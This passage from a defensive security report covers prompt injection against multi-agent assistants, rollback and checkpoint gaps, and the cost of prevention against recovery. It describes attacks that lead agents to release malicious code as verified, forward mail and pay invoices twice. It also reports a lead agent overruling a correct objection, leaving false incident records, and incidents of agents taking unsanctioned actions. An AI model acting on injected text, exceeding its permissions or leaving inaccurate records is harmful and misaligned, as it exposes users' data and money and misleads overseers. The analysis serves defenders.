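| The checkpoint leaves something out | The files return to an infected version, but the assistant's notes still record a clean scan |
| Saved parts come from different moments | The coder's context is from after a test, and its program is from before the fix that passed it |
| The outside world has changed | An old list of recipients includes an employee who has since left |
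| The replay gives a different result | A random spot check found a fault the first time and misses it the second |
| An outside action has no record | The coder creates a second access token because the rollback removed its record of the first, which still works |

An attacker can exploit any of these gaps without tampering with the checkpoint. Wu and colleagues used such gaps to make agents release malicious code as verified, forward real mail and pay an invoice twice. In each case the attacker influenced part of the task, caused an ordinary failure, and then relied on the normal recovery process to complete the attack.

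If the supplier's email is still in the inbox, it could also mislead the reader again during each replay. Restoring a checkpoint from after the reader opened the email is worse, because the text is already in the reader's context.

### Damaged logs and backups

All these repairs depend on reliable records. An attacker with the coder's permissions might delete the assistant's logs, as the attacker in the October LiteLLM incident deleted release records. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* argues that anyone claiming a recovery should disclose what remains uninspected. If the logs for 3 June are missing, staff should treat everything the assistant wrote that day as having no known source.

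A log can also carry an attack. *INFUSE* (2026) lists cloud logs among the places where researchers have found that attackers can plant instructions. If the log includes the supplier's email, an agent investigating the compromise will read the text that caused it. There is little evidence on how often such attacks succeed, but the investigating agent should still have only read-only tools.

Backups need protection from the agents they cover. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) compared two ways of storing backups of the files that hold an agent's state. Both could repair ordinary damage. When the attack also destroyed the agent's backups, only copies stored beyond the agent's reach survived, and these restored the files exactly in all eight attacks tested. Each restore removed the one legitimate change the researchers had made since the backup. Protected storage also preserves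 any false note already in the backup.

False alarms make that lost work add up. Suppose the assistant makes 60 good changes a day, the company backs it up every night, and each alarm triggers a rollback. An alarm at a random time of day discards 30 changes on average, so three false alarms in a five-day week would discard about 90 of 300 changes. The company can avoid most of this loss by rolling back only after someone has confirmed the compromise. Promptfoo's *Agent Over-Trigger Containment* similarly recommends requiring incident-response agents to obtain trusted evidence about a target before they can use a containment tool.

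### Code, models and people

The experiments favour fixed code wherever a step has one right answer that software can check.

| Recovery step | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Suspend permissions, revoke tokens and stop processes | Fixed code |
| Save and restore files, contexts and logs | Fixed code that no agent can change |
| Refuse repeated payments and used approvals | Fixed code, preferably at the service that acts on them |
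| Check security conditions before an action | Fixed code |
| Search logs, suggest a checkpoint or propose another route | A model that can't carry out its own suggestion |
| Rewrite a document or program from clean sources | A model, with its tools for outside actions switched off |
| Decide whether to pay again when no record shows if the first payment succeeded | A person |
| Discard good work, restore permissions or warn customers | A person |

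Wu and colleagues found cases showing that fixed code can still faithfully restore the wrong thing. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a machine-checkable specification of what a checkpoint and a resumed run must preserve, and measures how far five agent frameworks comply with it.

An agent that may be compromised shouldn't control when its own permissions are restored. Under the defence in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), an agent that has read untrusted content can still summarise and analyse, but the software blocks high-risk actions or requires approval for them. Its full permissions return only after a context reset or a procedure outside the model.

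A person is still needed when a second agent checks the first. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes an incident-response exercise in which the lead agent isolated the wrong network gateway. An analyst agent identified the right one and objected, but the lead replied that it had no authority to change the target and told the analyst to record the disagreement. The final records still named the wrong gateway, even in the field the analyst had filled in. A company should decide before an incident who can overrule the lead, and give that person a way to do it while the attacker is still connected.

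## How should effort be divided between prevention and recovery?

Time spent rehearsing the response to an incident leaves staff less time to close routes to the customer list. Few people argue for doing only one of these, but people disagree about which should come first and which jobs a company should give to agents at all.

### Guarantees for a restricted task

Systems like CaMeL and FIDES put prevention first. The best argument for this is that an attacker can keep sending emails until one gets past a filter, but if software outside the model blocks sending the customer list to any outsider, later attempts fail for the same reason as the first.

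To get the guarantee, the company must narrow the task and describe every tool accurately. David C refers developers to this research, including a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that describes different architectures for different scenarios. A company could use a strict design for an agent that files invoices and a looser one for an agent that searches the web.

### Official advice: reduce the risk or leave the agent out

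David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), assumes that some injections will always succeed. He asks developers to reduce both the chance that an injection succeeds and the damage it can do. To estimate the damage, they should imagine giving the attacker direct access to every tool the model can call. If the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

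He supports this with the history of SQL injection. Researchers described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had defenses against it. Safer defaults came only after a decade of compromises and leaks. He fears that language models will follow the same pattern, which is a reason to put effort into prevention before companies have built agents into most of their software.

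In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from five countries tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest simplifying or dropping a repetitive process before automating it. They say that until security practices mature, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

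The same guidance recommends that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. An organisation that kept to low-risk tasks would have little need for these approvals. But the agencies note that agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence, so the agencies may expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than the guidance advises.

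The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. It recommends denying network connections by default, using short-lived credentials and being able to halt all agent activity immediately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. In an earlier article carried by New Business, the NCSC advises that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions.

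The Open Worldwide Application Security Project's (OWASP) *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* (June 2026) lists known software flaws, suppliers' warnings and breach reports, whereas the previous year's edition listed plausible threats, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. These records show that compromises happen, but calculating how often attacks succeed would also require a count of failed attempts.

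The OWASP guide also includes a model for judging whether a company's governance is mature enough for the agents it deploys. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) quotes Ariel Fogel, one of the guide's leads, who thinks most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them. If he is right, many companies don't have the list of tools and permissions they need for both a closure argument and a repair.

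### Traditions that plan for failure

Researchers who study intrusion tolerance assume that attackers will get into part of a system. In 1985, Fraga and Powell designed a file system that cut files into fragments and scattered them over several machines, so that an attacker who captured one machine learned little. Later researchers distinguish an intrusion, in which an attacker gets into part of the system, from a failure, in which the system no longer does what it was designed to do. The designer tries to keep an intrusion from causing a failure.

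Around 2000, Castro and Liskov added proactive recovery to their system, so that it restores each machine on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a compromise. The system can survive any number of break-ins over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of the machines are faulty within the same short period. The office assistant could similarly restart all five agents from clean copies every night. This would clear some compromises that no monitor had noticed, but the false note would remain in shared memory.

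Recovery-oriented computing, a project that researchers at Berkeley and Stanford began in the early 2000s, treats software faults and operator mistakes as facts to cope with. Brown and Patterson's rewindable email store came from this work. The basic argument uses the definition of availability, the share of time a service works:

$$A=\frac{\text{MTTF}}{\text{MTTF}+\text{MTTR}},$$

where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to repair. A service that fails every 1,000 hours and takes 10 hours to repair works 99.0% of the time. Making failures ten times rarer raises this to 99.9%, and so does repairing them ten times faster. Repair time is also easier to measure, because engineers can cause a fault and time the repair instead of waiting months for the next failure.

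This reasoning applies better to a deleted file or a false note than to a leaked customer list, because no repair can undo the leak. Also, unlike an ordinary fault, an attacker can seek out the part of the system that is slowest to recover.

### A formula for expected loss

A simple formula can compare spending on prevention with spending on recovery:

$$E=n\,p\,\bigl[(1-d)L+d\,r\bigr].$$

Here $n$ is the number of hostile attempts per year, $p$ is the chance that an attempt compromises the system, and $d$ is the chance of catching a compromise before it does irreversible harm. $L$ is the full loss from a compromise that isn't caught in time, and $r$ is the cost of repairing one that is.

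The following numbers are illustrative. An office assistant receives 1,000 hostile emails a year, and 1% of them compromise it. Staff catch 80% of the compromises in time. A compromise they miss costs $100,000, and a repair costs $2,000.

| Change | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| None | $216,000 |
| Halve the chance of compromise, to 0.5% | $108,000 |
| Catch 95% of compromises in time | $69,000 |
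| Halve the cost of repair, to $1,000 | $208,000 |
| The harm is immediate disclosure, so staff catch none in time | $1,000,000 |

The two compromises that staff miss account for $200,000 of the original $216,000, so catching more compromises in time saves far more than making repairs cheaper. Each extra percentage point caught saves $9,800. Halving the chance of compromise saves $108,000, about as much as raising the share caught by 11 percentage points. The better choice depends on what each would cost.

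The value of each measure also depends on the other. If staff already catch 95% of compromises, halving the chance of compromise saves only $34,500 a year, compared with $108,000 before.

When disclosure is immediate, repair doesn't affect the result. The company can prevent more attacks, reduce the loss by exposing fewer records, or use an outbox to delay disclosure.

Catching more attacks in time usually requires reacting faster, which automation can help with, but an automatic response can also break the company's own systems. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes an NCSC framework for rating the risk of each defensive action and automating the least risky ones, which often only advise a person. Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks research is still needed on how to prove that a supposedly low-risk action is low-risk. For the office assistant, holding one email is a better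 candidate for automation than restoring last week's memory.

### Where the formula misleads

Attackers can change several of these numbers. Suppose the assistant has two equally weak routes, one to a harm that staff catch 95% of the time and one to immediate disclosure. The expected loss is $534,500 if the 1,000 attempts are split evenly between the routes, but $1 million if attackers learn that disclosure works better and all choose it. An average catch rate across all routes would hide this difference, so a company should calculate the loss for each route.

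The number of attempted attacks can also grow. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that criminals have adopted agent-based tools built for legitimate security testing and use them to attack organisations cheaply. The security company Infrawatch has tracked 10,848 services running such tools.

These tools scan for leaked passwords and badly configured systems, not for agents that read email. But if hostile emails became similarly easy to write and test, and attackers made ten times as many attempts, the expected loss would rise from $216,000 to $2.16 million. The company would still lose nothing through a route it had fully closed.

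The NCSC's advice on these tools includes honeytokens, which are decoys placed where no legitimate user would go. The company could add an invented customer to its list and have the mail server hold any message containing that name. This would take little effort and would catch some leaks that other monitors miss, but it would not catch an upload that bypasses the mail server.

Many failures may also happen at once. Yang and colleagues warn that agents that share a model can share its weaknesses. Suppose that no attack works in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year someone finds a text that works in all 1,000 attempts. The average is still 10 compromises a year and the formula still gives $216,000, but the bad year costs $21.6 million. Staff who could handle 10 compromises would probably not keep up with 1,000. If they caught only 10% in time, the bad year would cost about $90 million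 and the yearly average would rise to $902,000.

Even an accurate average can be a poor guide if one loss would end the company. A second condition can cover this:

$$P(\text{loss in a year} > B)\le \alpha,$$

where $B$ is the largest loss the company could survive and $\alpha$ is the chance it accepts of exceeding it. A company with $2 million in reserves could afford $216,000 every year but not $21.6 million once. This condition puts a number on David C's advice to avoid uses whose remaining risk an organisation can't bear. If no affordable control satisfies it, the company should leave the agent out.

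A control can cost more than it saves. Suppose a control that halves the chance of compromise costs $60,000 a year and also blocks legitimate work worth $70,000. It costs $130,000 in total and saves $108,000, so the company would do better without it, unless it needs the control to keep a ruinous loss unlikely enough. Raising the catch rate to 95% saves $147,000 a year before subtracting the cost of the monitor, the delays and the staff time spent on false alarms.

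Repairs can also fail. In *MemSecBench*, repairs removed the poison from 86.3% of successfully poisoned memories. If a failed repair led to the full loss, the expected loss in the example would rise from $216,000 to about $326,000 at that success rate. Rehearsals that make repairs more complete can therefore save much more than measures that only make repairs cheaper.

Finally, companies don't know most of these numbers. The catch rate is especially easy to overestimate because unnoticed compromises aren't counted. If staff know of 10 compromises and caught eight in time, the rate looks like 80%. If another 10 went unnoticed and did their full damage, the true rate is 40% and the loss is about $1.2 million.

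Some researchers try to decide where protection matters most without estimating a company's losses. Yang and colleagues describe MESA, which ranks the links between agents by their importance to security, and SafeSieve, which gradually removes communication links. They consider it unresolved how well such rankings carry over to other tasks, models and attacks. In a system as small as the office assistant, staff can choose which links to protect by hand, starting with those into the coder and the mailer.

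### A research assistant with public data

A company whose agents search the public web, keep notes and write reports can close nearly every route to a serious leak by limiting their access. The agents don't need private files, a mail account or passwords, and a proxy can restrict their web requests to reading pages.

The company can't eliminate the risk that a false web page will lead to a false report, so it should spend most of its effort on tracing and correcting errors. It can keep old versions of the notes, record the source of each claim, and hold every report as a draft until a person has checked the important claims.

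Staff can rehearse recovery by picking a source at random, pretending it is hostile, and timing how long they take to find and rewrite every note and report that used it. This also tests whether the agents record their sources properly.

A company shouldn't deploy this system where people or software will act on a report without checking it, for instance by buying shares automatically. It should also watch what employees ask, because a search about a planned takeover can disclose the plan even if every page the assistant reads is public.

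### A coding team with version control

Coding agents read issue reports, web pages and code from strangers. With version control, staff can usually undo a bad change until the company releases it. The company can therefore let agents edit freely on a separate branch and concentrate prevention on credentials, network access and releases.

The October attack on LiteLLM, which relied on an owner's token stored in its agent platform, shows why credentials matter. An agent that only proposes changes doesn't need a token for publishing software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, and separate environments in which agents can't write to the logs.

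Merges and releases are the actions to carry out in stages. A person reviews each change before it joins the main code, and a separate system builds the release from that code. The agents can't start this system or change its rules. If the program handles anything valuable, the company can hold the release for a day while other people test it.

Version control can't reverse everything an agent does. If an agent puts a password into a public repository, removing it in the next version leaves it in the history and in any copy that someone has already downloaded. Restoring the code also doesn't stop a background process that an agent started. Staff should rehearse replacing every credential the agents can reach, stopping all their processes, rebuilding from a known good version and withdrawing a release. The rehearsal will also show whether anyone can list those credentials, and it is a serious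 problem if nobody can.

Agents shouldn't publish directly to customers or change live systems without an independent check. A company also shouldn't use this arrangement for secret code unless it has closed the agents' network routes as carefully as the office assistant's.

### Payments and private records

Official guidance weighs against using an assistant that handles both payments and private records, since neither the data nor the task is low-risk. Designers of systems with security guarantees could argue that a restricted version is acceptable if software outside the model controls every payment and disclosure. This is convincing for an assistant that matches invoices to orders, but not for one that does whatever its incoming mail requires.

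The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe how an attacker could exploit an agent that checks permissions only when it starts. In their example, a company's support agent retrieves account information using another firm's scheduling component and relies on the stored result of its first permission check. An attacker who takes over the component can use account functions that should require a fresh check for each request, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

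The company should first block every way that outside text could cause the release of private records. The records system should check each request separately and return only the fields the task needs. Outside recipients should come from a list that no agent can edit. The assistant should take bank account numbers from the company's own records, never from an invoice or email.

Payments prepared by the assistant can wait in a queue until software has compared each one with an order and a person releases the batch. A change of bank details needs a longer hold and a phone call to a number the company already has. Staff should rehearse freezing the queue, asking the bank to recall a payment, revoking the assistant's access and warning customers.

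Better models alone are unlikely to make immediate disclosure safe enough. In the example with 1,000 attempts a year and a $100,000 loss per disclosure, the company would have to reduce the chance of compromise to 0.069% to cut the expected loss from disclosure to $69,000. At the 0.18% rate from Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5 with probes, it would still expect about two disclosures and a loss of $180,000 a year. That test didn't measure this system, but it gives a rough idea of how much an exit check or a smaller set of records would have to reduce the loss.

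The company shouldn't deploy the assistant if strangers can influence both which records it opens and where it sends them. It should also wait if staff can't stop payments immediately, or if one leak could put the company out of business. The company can still use agents to draft replies or sort invoices while people keep control of the records and the money.

### Does planning for recovery excuse weak prevention?

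A company that gets better at catching compromises may decide it can tolerate more of them. In the example, raising the catch rate from 80% to 95% would let the chance of compromise rise from 1% to about 3.1% without changing the expected loss of $216,000.

This would be a mistake if some attacks led straight to disclosure. Suppose one compromise in ten does, and staff can catch only the other nine. The company's expected loss starts at $294,400. Better detection reduces it to $162,100, but if the chance of compromise then rises to 3.1%, the expected loss rises to about $507,000, which is more than before the company improved its detection.

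A company can first set its requirements for preventing irreversible harm and keep them in place even if recovery improves. It can then divide the rest of its budget between prevention and recovery according to which saves more. For example, a coding team can accept frequent bad edits on a branch while giving its agents no access to the release credentials.

Neglecting recovery can weaken prevention too. LiteLLM's rebuilt release pipeline didn't prevent the October attack, which began with an exposed key that staff had never revoked.
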